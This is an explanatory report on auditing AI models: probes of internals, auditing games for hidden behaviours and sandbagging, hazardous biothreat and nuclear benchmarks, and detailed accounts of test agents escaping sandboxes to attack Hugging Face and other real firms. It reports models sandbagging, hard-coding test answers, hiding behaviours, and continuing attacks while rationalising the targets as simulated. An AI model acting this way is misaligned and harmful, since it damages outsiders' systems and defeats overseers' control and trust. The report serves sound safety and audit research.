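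Catching manipulation depended on access to the model's internals. A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50 however many queries it had, because the substituted answer was a real answer from the same model. The layer nearest the input helped noticeably, probably because it retained input details that later layers had lost. Access to internals can help an auditor check the developer as well as the model, because a dishonest developer can easily swap one answer for another but would find it harder to fake a consistent set of activations.

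In the lie-detection task, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. This is encouraging for security because a developer could share only that layer. But the benefit varied between models. For Google's Gemma, the score was 0.91 with only the text of the reply, and full access added 0.08. For Mistral, the text-only score was 0.78, and full access added 0.21. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

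Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power, in which combinations that give the same score can substitute for each other. In lie detection, access to one hidden layer raised the score more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. The average score was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score reached 0.98. An auditor and a developer could use such figures to negotiate whether extra queries fairly make up for a refusal to share internals.

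The rates are unlikely to carry over to other audits. The small classifiers had fewer than 1,000 weights each, while the largest language model had 72 billion. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and on one new kind they did no better than chance. The lies used in training came from models instructed to deceive. The probes could not read those instructions directly, but Goyal and colleagues suggest that the activations may partly have reflected them. If so, some of the benefit of the hidden layer came from detecting instructions that would be absent if a model deceived people unprompted.

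### Where internals helped less than hoped

Broader tests have been less favourable to using a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per attempt.

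With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied passages for the model under test to continue. White-box tools, which do use internals, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

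Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable one might do better.

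*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute and two partners ran on detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team spent 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers but classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and missed one sandbagger. Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model, and Taylor and colleagues judged them more effective than black-box methods. But harmless quirks that the first team had planted, such as a habit of using double negatives, set off false alarms, and the second team found the probe readings hard to trust.

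Grey-box access worked best. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. An auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be, but not whether it was hiding anything, may learn more from fine-tuning than from reading activations.

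*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) found that white-box tools consistently improved on plain questioning, but the best black-box methods outperformed them in some settings. A model can refuse an auditor's direct request for a secret without drawing on the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it.

Outputs can also be enough for an audit when a model writes out its reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits did best on models that mentioned their planted bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79 between audit success and mentioning the bias. Developers may therefore reduce auditors' need for access to internals by letting them read the full reasoning, as long as it stays candid.

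In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviours, sometimes to defeat the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues think such models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults develop during ordinary training. So far, the case for access to internals is stronger for narrow questions, such as whether a model has recognised a test or a developer has swapped an answer, than for an open search for unknown faults.

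### What activations give away

An auditor who receives a model's activations immediately learns its basic design. If each token comes with 100 lists of 8,192 numbers, the model has 100 layers and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers. Developers often keep such details secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations can also help someone infer the weights.

Internals can also reveal how a developer trained its model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it had wrongly identified the user as a native speaker of that language. This led Anthropic to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The discovery helped Anthropic fix the problem, but an outside auditor with the same tool could learn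 things about the training data that the developer had not chosen to share.

Knowing where a safeguard sits inside a model can also help someone with a copy of the weights to remove it.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability research prompted by an audit may also help developers to build more capable models, including developers with little interest in safety, because it improves understanding of how models work. In 2023 researchers debated whether this was a reason to keep some work on mechanistic interpretability private. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its parts compute.

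*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a forum post that collected several researchers' opinions, sets out the case for openness. Making AI safe probably requires many people to build on one another's work, and newcomers can't do that with documents that circulate only among friends. Publishing also exposes mistakes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large and thriving field and thought secrecy would stifle it. He argued that researchers should mostly avoid projects that would do direct harm if published, and that trying to predict indirect effects leads to paralysis. Stephen Casper, who led the paper on black-box audits, added that many methods for making models easier to interpret also make them less capable, which is a reason to share them.

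*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* presents a case for caution, starting with the fact that publication can't be reversed. It also argues that a tool's usefulness for safety and its usefulness for capabilities probably rise together, so past work may have had little effect on capabilities only because the tools were still weak. Lucius, a contributor, thought that reliably detecting deception might require enough understanding to write a language model by hand, and that such knowledge would probably lead to much more powerful systems. The post reports that Nate Soares favoured a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

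Both sides discussed H3, a language model design published in December 2022 that needs less computation to handle long texts. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation for one central step in the standard design, but only slightly more than doubles it in H3. *Interpretability externalities case study* points out that the H3 paper credited Anthropic's interpretability work as an inspiration. One person replied that no idea inspired by interpretability had yet contributed to a leading model. Another countered that interpretability had done just as little for safety, and that capabilities researchers will make more use of any new finding because there are far more of them. That doesn't necessarily follow, because if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while safety researchers with few good options could gain a great deal from it.

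Later writing gives some support to the worry that interpretability research can speed up capabilities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford University website, credits close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements", though it offers this as a defence of interpretability. Much of that study was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, so it is weaker evidence about safety audits.

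Publication can also weaken the tests. The 2023 post warned that developers might train models to pass published tests for deception, and that future models might be exposed to descriptions of the methods used to check them. By 2026 this was a practical concern. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the auditing game, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the paper describing the original game.

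The 2023 post recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. If work had a high potential to advance capabilities, researchers would first show it to a few trusted people. They would publish the rest widely. According to the post, fundamental insights are the riskiest to share, and detection methods such as probes are much less risky. Most audit tools fall into the safer group, and researchers have published many of them. Sheshadri and colleagues released all their models and their investigating agent, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished tools for open models.

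### Why the analysis has to run beside the model

An auditor who studies activations needs a very large amount of data. As an illustration, take a model with 100 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token, stored in two bytes each:

100 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,638,400 bytes,

or about 1.6 megabytes per token. A million tokens, the length of several novels, would yield about 1.6 terabytes. That is more than the weights of many models. At two bytes per weight, the largest model that Goyal and colleagues audited takes up about 144 gigabytes, less than a tenth as much.

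The outbound limit of 100 megabytes a day would delay a thief for decades, but it would also let an auditor take away the activations for only about 61 tokens a day. The full set of activations is 1.6 terabytes and would take almost 45 years. To release it within 30 days, the developer would have to allow about 55 gigabytes a day, and at that rate a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in under three weeks. Gradients cause the same problem, because a complete set of gradients for the weights contains as many numbers as the weights.

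Some studies need to export much less. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a reply. In the illustrative model, one layer's average is about 16 kilobytes, so 3,000 replies would need only 49 megabytes, half a day's allowance. But a program still has to calculate the averages where the full activations are. An auditor looking for unknown faults also can't tell in advance which layers and tokens will matter, so discarding most of them early could lose the evidence.

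Some tools are also too sensitive to leave the developer's machines. The tool that describes activations in sentences contains a complete, slightly altered copy of the model, so an auditor who copied it elsewhere would have most of what someone stealing the model would want.

The auditor's analysis therefore has to run where the model is hosted, with only small results, such as probe scores, charts and short descriptions, leaving within the limit on outbound data. This protects the developer better than the auditor, because a developer that can watch the auditor's tools could train its next model to pass them, unless the tools run somewhere the developer cannot see, such as a secure enclave.

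## Tests that need hazardous knowledge

Even with deep access to a model, an auditor still needs to know what to ask it. To find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, the auditor needs questions about making weapons and has to know which answers would work. Writing such a test means gathering some of the knowledge that the developer wants to keep the model from giving out.

### What goes into a test

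Experts first decide which tasks an attacker must complete to obtain a weapon and where people tend to get stuck. They then write questions about those tasks, along with the correct answers and, for open-ended questions, rules for telling a workable answer from one that only sounds right. The questions show which obstacles the experts take seriously, and the answers explain how to get past them.

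The grading rules can be the most revealing part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 1-to-10 scale for grading laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component, so whoever writes the grading rules has to specify which components are essential. The institute also tried selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid. It doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks.

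Test writers can reduce the hazard by asking about harmless microbes instead of the ones most associated with weapons, but the test may then measure the wrong thing. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the published literature on a notorious pathogen may differ greatly from that on its harmless substitute. A model trained on both may be better at one than the other, and nobody can tell in advance which.

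### Question sets

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues wanted a test that any researcher could use, but they thought publishing a collection of dangerous facts would make attackers more capable. They therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one part of them.

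Before publication, the team removed every question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set to test how much the filtering had reduced the benchmark's usefulness. Two openly available models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, so the safer questions were a good substitute for the more dangerous ones, at least for those models.

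A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model could help one, because the model may know isolated facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

Publishing the test also let researchers work on a remedy called "unlearning", which means altering a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge. Li and colleagues used the test to measure how well their unlearning method worked. It cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would give 25%), while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the method also removed some knowledge of introductory virology, which is closely related to the knowledge it targeted.

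SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks a model to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory. SecureBio wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review by the research group Epoch AI of eight AI companies' tests. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The leading model in the original VCT study outperformed 94% of the experts, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

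Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz. Testing unpublished know-how makes the VCT more informative but also more sensitive, because its answer key would give readers information they couldn't find in a library. SecureBio has not published the full set, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported results on some version of it.

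Ackerman and colleagues built a test with no answer key, which they argue makes it less hazardous. It has 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons, some of which name highly dangerous species. Without a key, specialists have to grade every answer by hand. In a pilot on one model, 15 specialists graded 942 answers between them, each rating about 200 to 400. The graded answers are a new hazard, because they amount to a collection of dangerous advice sorted by quality. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model, which anyone could download, because it refused so few prompts that publicising its results might help attackers.

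### Trials with people

A question set tests a model alone, whereas an uplift trial tests what people can do with a model's help. Early trials were small. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) describe two trials from 2023 and early 2024 in which access to a leading model did not significantly improve people's plans for an attack. They warn against treating either result as a forecast for later models.

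Later trials had clearer results, though they measured different things. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write a protocol for a virology task. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices questions from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from three companies, with the models' safety filters off. Participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

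| Trial | What participants had to do | Model users compared with internet-only group | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Write a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds of success | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answer biology questions | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete the main laboratory sequence | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% | 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate |

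The first result compares odds, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 20% of the internet-only group had written a feasible protocol, their odds of success would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%. That would be a large improvement, but the success rate would be 2.7 times as high, not 4.7 times.

The laboratory trial did not find a significant effect, but so few people finished (four with models and five without) that it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would therefore probably have detected an effect on finished work as large as the one the institute found for written protocols, but it might have missed a smaller effect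 that would still be worrying.

Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. Model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that using a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video can show hand movements that text cannot.

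CSIS compares the protocol result with the laboratory result and treats the protocol result as evidence about writing, not production. That is a fair reading for models from mid-2025, but newer models have since overtaken those used in both the laboratory trial and Zhang and colleagues' study. Evidence also conflicts on whether novices who use a model more are more likely to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute reports that they were in its own laboratory studies, but Hong and colleagues tested for this pattern in one task and did not find it.

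An uplift trial has a hazard that a question set lacks, because it teaches people. To learn whether a model makes novices more capable, researchers have to let some of them become more capable. Hong and colleagues limited this hazard by choosing a type of virus used in gene therapy. They also equipped the laboratory in advance and gave participants separate tasks, so nobody had to buy materials or run a whole project. These choices made the trial safer but less realistic.

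Hong and colleagues published an unusually full account, including how far participants got. These details help developers decide which kinds of assistance to block, but they could also show an attacker where to seek expert help. A board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has proposed its own tiers for deciding who should see such results.

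### Training a model to do its worst

Pannu and colleagues describe how quickly others can undo a precaution once a model's weights are public. Researchers left certain viruses out of a genetics model's training data, but within a few weeks other scientists had fine-tuned the published model on data about such viruses.

In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous such changes could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe acting as a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology and hacking, using OpenAI's own methods.

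The exercise revealed a danger that an ordinary test would have missed. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the human experts. The altered version still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI judged the overall risk against existing models. The altered version did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's own models, on all but one of the company's biology tests. o3 was itself below the level that OpenAI calls "High", at which a model gives novices real help in creating a known biological threat. On four further tests by SecureBio, the altered version was about level with o3 and scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than an open model from DeepSeek. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival open models, so the comparison probably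 exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

To run this test, OpenAI had to build the model it was worried about. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI kept the altered versions internal, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. Wallace and colleagues published only a broad outline of the method.

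A thief who stole the altered version would have avoided the cost of training it and the work of assembling the data, which Wallace and colleagues think most novices could not have done. But the thief would still have had a weaker biology assistant than a version of o3 that did not refuse. Training a developer's most capable model in the same way would be far more hazardous, because a thief could not get comparable help elsewhere. It would also be more informative if the developer planned to release that model's weights. The hazard and value of worst-case training both rise with the model's ability, so the altered copy needs at least as much protection as the original.

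### Nuclear tests

Private companies can write biology tests because most of the underlying science is public, but US law treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it comes into existence, whoever produces it. Access is restricted to people with government clearance. An AI company without cleared staff and facilities can't lawfully put such information into a test, so the most relevant questions have to come from the government.

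Anthropic has worked on such tests since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists test Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, so readers can't tell how hard the tests are or how the models did.

One publicly known product of the partnership is a filter for nuclear conversations. Anthropic built it using the agency's list of warning signs, which the company's engineers could see without access to the most secret material. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the filter had told worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. Cleared specialists can thus turn secret knowledge into a safeguard that others can use, but outsiders still cannot check the tests behind it.

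Few people could use a leaked test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge. CSIS notes that a model can't supply enriched uranium, specialised factories or the authority of a state, and cites research suggesting that AI would mainly help governments that already have scientists and a nuclear industry. Those governments are also among those best able to steal a test, so the small number of potential users is little reassurance.

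### How much a leak would add

The case for secrecy depends on how much an attacker would learn from a test that he or she could not find elsewhere. For WMDP, the private questions give a clue. The larger of the two models that Li and colleagues tested scored 76.3% on the public biology questions and about the same on the private ones. If it guessed among the four choices whenever it did not know, it knew the answers to about

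(76.3 − 25) ÷ 75 = 68%

of the questions. Language models learn mostly from public text, so much of what the experts had judged too sensitive to print was probably public already, or easy to work out from what was.

Answer keys also become less useful to attackers as models improve. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards. Someone who can ask a model that outperforms virologists has little use for a list of questions it already answers correctly. The questions that models still get wrong are more hazardous, and testers need those most.

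Even if every fact in a test is public, the selection may reveal which facts are most useful to an attacker. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. In an invented example, an attacker has found 100 published methods, of which 5 would work, and needs a month to try each one. Trying them in random order, the attacker would need an average of 101 ÷ 6, or about 17 months, to reach one that works. A leaked test that narrowed the choice to 10 methods, including the same 5, would cut the average to 11 ÷ 6, or less than 2 months, saving the attacker 15 months without revealing any new science.

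How much a good list would help attackers depends on whether finding the right method is their main obstacle. The laboratory trial suggests that for novices it is only part of the problem, since about 95% of them failed to complete the main sequence even with a clear goal and an equipped laboratory. A skilled group with its own laboratory might gain more from the list.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled partly because they couldn't tell when a model was wrong. An answer key or a set of graded responses would solve that problem for the questions it covered. It could also help someone train a model. Wallace and colleagues included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training data for their worst-case version, but they used many other sources too, so their results don't show how much WMDP contributed.

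The hazard is probably small for questions like WMDP's, and larger for unpublished know-how, detailed grading rules and graded answers from a capable model. Facts about the test itself, such as how many questions it has or how experts scored, pose almost no hazard. A developer could publish most of those facts and still keep the dangerous parts secret.

### What secrecy hides

Ho and Berg found that four of the eight companies they reviewed had published no information about tests for biological risk by June 2025. The other four varied widely in how much they disclosed. Ho and Berg accept that publishing some details could help attackers, but they think this is "unlikely to be the full story", because the companies' reports also left out harmless information that readers needed.

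One of their examples comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In a trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold appeared to be 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range, which it could have done without giving an attacker any information about weapons.

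*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM. It came out after the reports, so the comparison shows where the reports lacked detail, not that the companies had broken a rule.

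Leaving out even basic information can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. When SecureBio used the harder format it recommends, which requires a model to identify every correct statement, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had faced a harder format on one of the six.

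Private tests can also be too small for precise conclusions. Anthropic's report included 33 private questions about biological weapons. If a model got 80% right, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a set as large as WMDP. Because the questions were private, readers could not tell whether they required simple facts or detailed planning, and outsiders could not repeat the test on another company's model.

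Public tests fail in a different way, by becoming less informative. Ho and Berg found that two of the three most common ones, including WMDP, were largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that leading models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Publication may speed this up, because questions posted online can enter a model's training data. It can also compromise trials with people. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the sets early.

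Saturation removes the main use of these tests, which was to show through a low score that a model was safe. By 2026 low scores that could offer this reassurance were hard to find. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four test sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, and models working alone often did better still. Developers therefore need harder tests, which usually contain more knowledge that they can't publish. Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its protections for Claude Opus 4, because the existing evidence could not rule out a serious risk, even though it was too weak to prove one.

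Keeping a sound test secret protects the public, but secrecy also benefits a company with a poor test, because nobody can point out the test's faults. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Critics noticed the odd threshold and the easier VCT format only because the companies had published enough detail.

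*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate the two kinds of secrecy. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. Reed and colleagues also suggest publishing one example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done. These steps would expose a poorly designed test at little risk, but they would not let other scientists repeat it, so readers would still have to trust the judgement of the few people who had seen the questions. An independent body that wrote its own questions would also need a way to keep them from the developer.

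## Tests that harm outsiders while they run

A test of hacking ability can do harm while it is running because it asks the model to act, whereas leaked test questions do harm only if someone reads them and acts on them. The model works as an agent, running programs, reading the results and choosing its next step, sometimes for many hours. If it reaches a real computer system instead of a practice one, the people harmed are that system's owners, who have usually never heard of the test.

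### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers test hacking ability to find out what the underlying model can do, so they remove the protections that would stop it from trying. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had run the filters from three of its newer models over the records of three hacking tests conducted without such protections. Every filter was triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. A model tested behind such a filter would score close to zero, however capable it was.

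Testers differ in how much protection they remove. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company removed filters and monitoring but kept the model's safety training. OpenAI (2026) also ran its tests without filters, using models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks.

The main protection for outsiders is then the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the model's actions away from real systems. OpenAI later estimated how much other protection it had given up. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise computer systems during one hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions.

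### The Hugging Face incident

That test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, mainly a research model that it never intended to release. The agents obtained internet access and a way to communicate with one another, neither of which OpenAI had given them.

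About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and used people's accounts on other services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

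Staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity knocks out an internal service; the security team opens an investigation, makes repairs and lets testing resume |
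| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own test was the source.

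A team at OpenAI had seen both the message board and the internet access in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know this. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests with the same models. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

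OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on July 23 and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found six runs, in three incidents, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic published its findings on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

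All six runs used exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each exercise gave Claude a fictional target to attack. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

The first search missed some records, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those records included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious, so the final count is four incidents in seven runs.

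| Model | Runs | What happened | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
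| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application after failing to reach its intended target | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

This count covers only Anthropic's own hacking tests. It leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

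Six failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500. Developers run these tests thousands of times, so even a low rate can produce failures. The failures were also not independent, since four of the six came from a single badly designed exercise. A fault in one exercise can affect every run that uses it, so the average rate is a poor guide to the risk of any particular test.

### Faulty environments and false instructions

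The two companies' sandboxes failed in different ways. OpenAI had meant to seal its sandbox, but the agents found a way out. The Claude models went through a connection that should not have been there, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access. Neither discovered the mistake before testing began. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A routine check of the connection could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but would probably not have prevented OpenAI's.

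Anthropic made matters worse by telling Claude that it had no internet access. The statement was false, and it gave the model a reason to treat any real system it encountered as part of the exercise. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open.

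Even a clear instruction can lose its effect during a long test. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its record close to harmful actions and added a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a single warning at the start would be weak protection.

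### Models that kept going

In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated. By September it had changed its view and concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

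The evidence for this change came mainly from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the original run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way. So it could recognise the signs, but rarely did so during the task.

Another experiment tested whether better evidence would have changed what the model did. Anthropic returned the model to the point where it was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, then added signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of attempts in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet. Even then,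 in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

These experiments are limited because the model restarted partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and another AI model simulated some of the responses from outside systems. The results still make it hard to blame the false instruction alone. The internal research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first looked, because when Anthropic replayed that run, the model continued the attack in most of the new versions.

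OpenAI's agents also persisted, especially when they could not solve a task. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given the agents far more computation for reasoning than its customers can use, and some agents tried riskier approaches as they used more of it.

Training probably contributed at both companies. OpenAI found that agents in an earlier training run had sometimes been rewarded after probing parts of their environment that they should have left alone. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task. It chose the version without these exercises, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged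 about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

### Slow review

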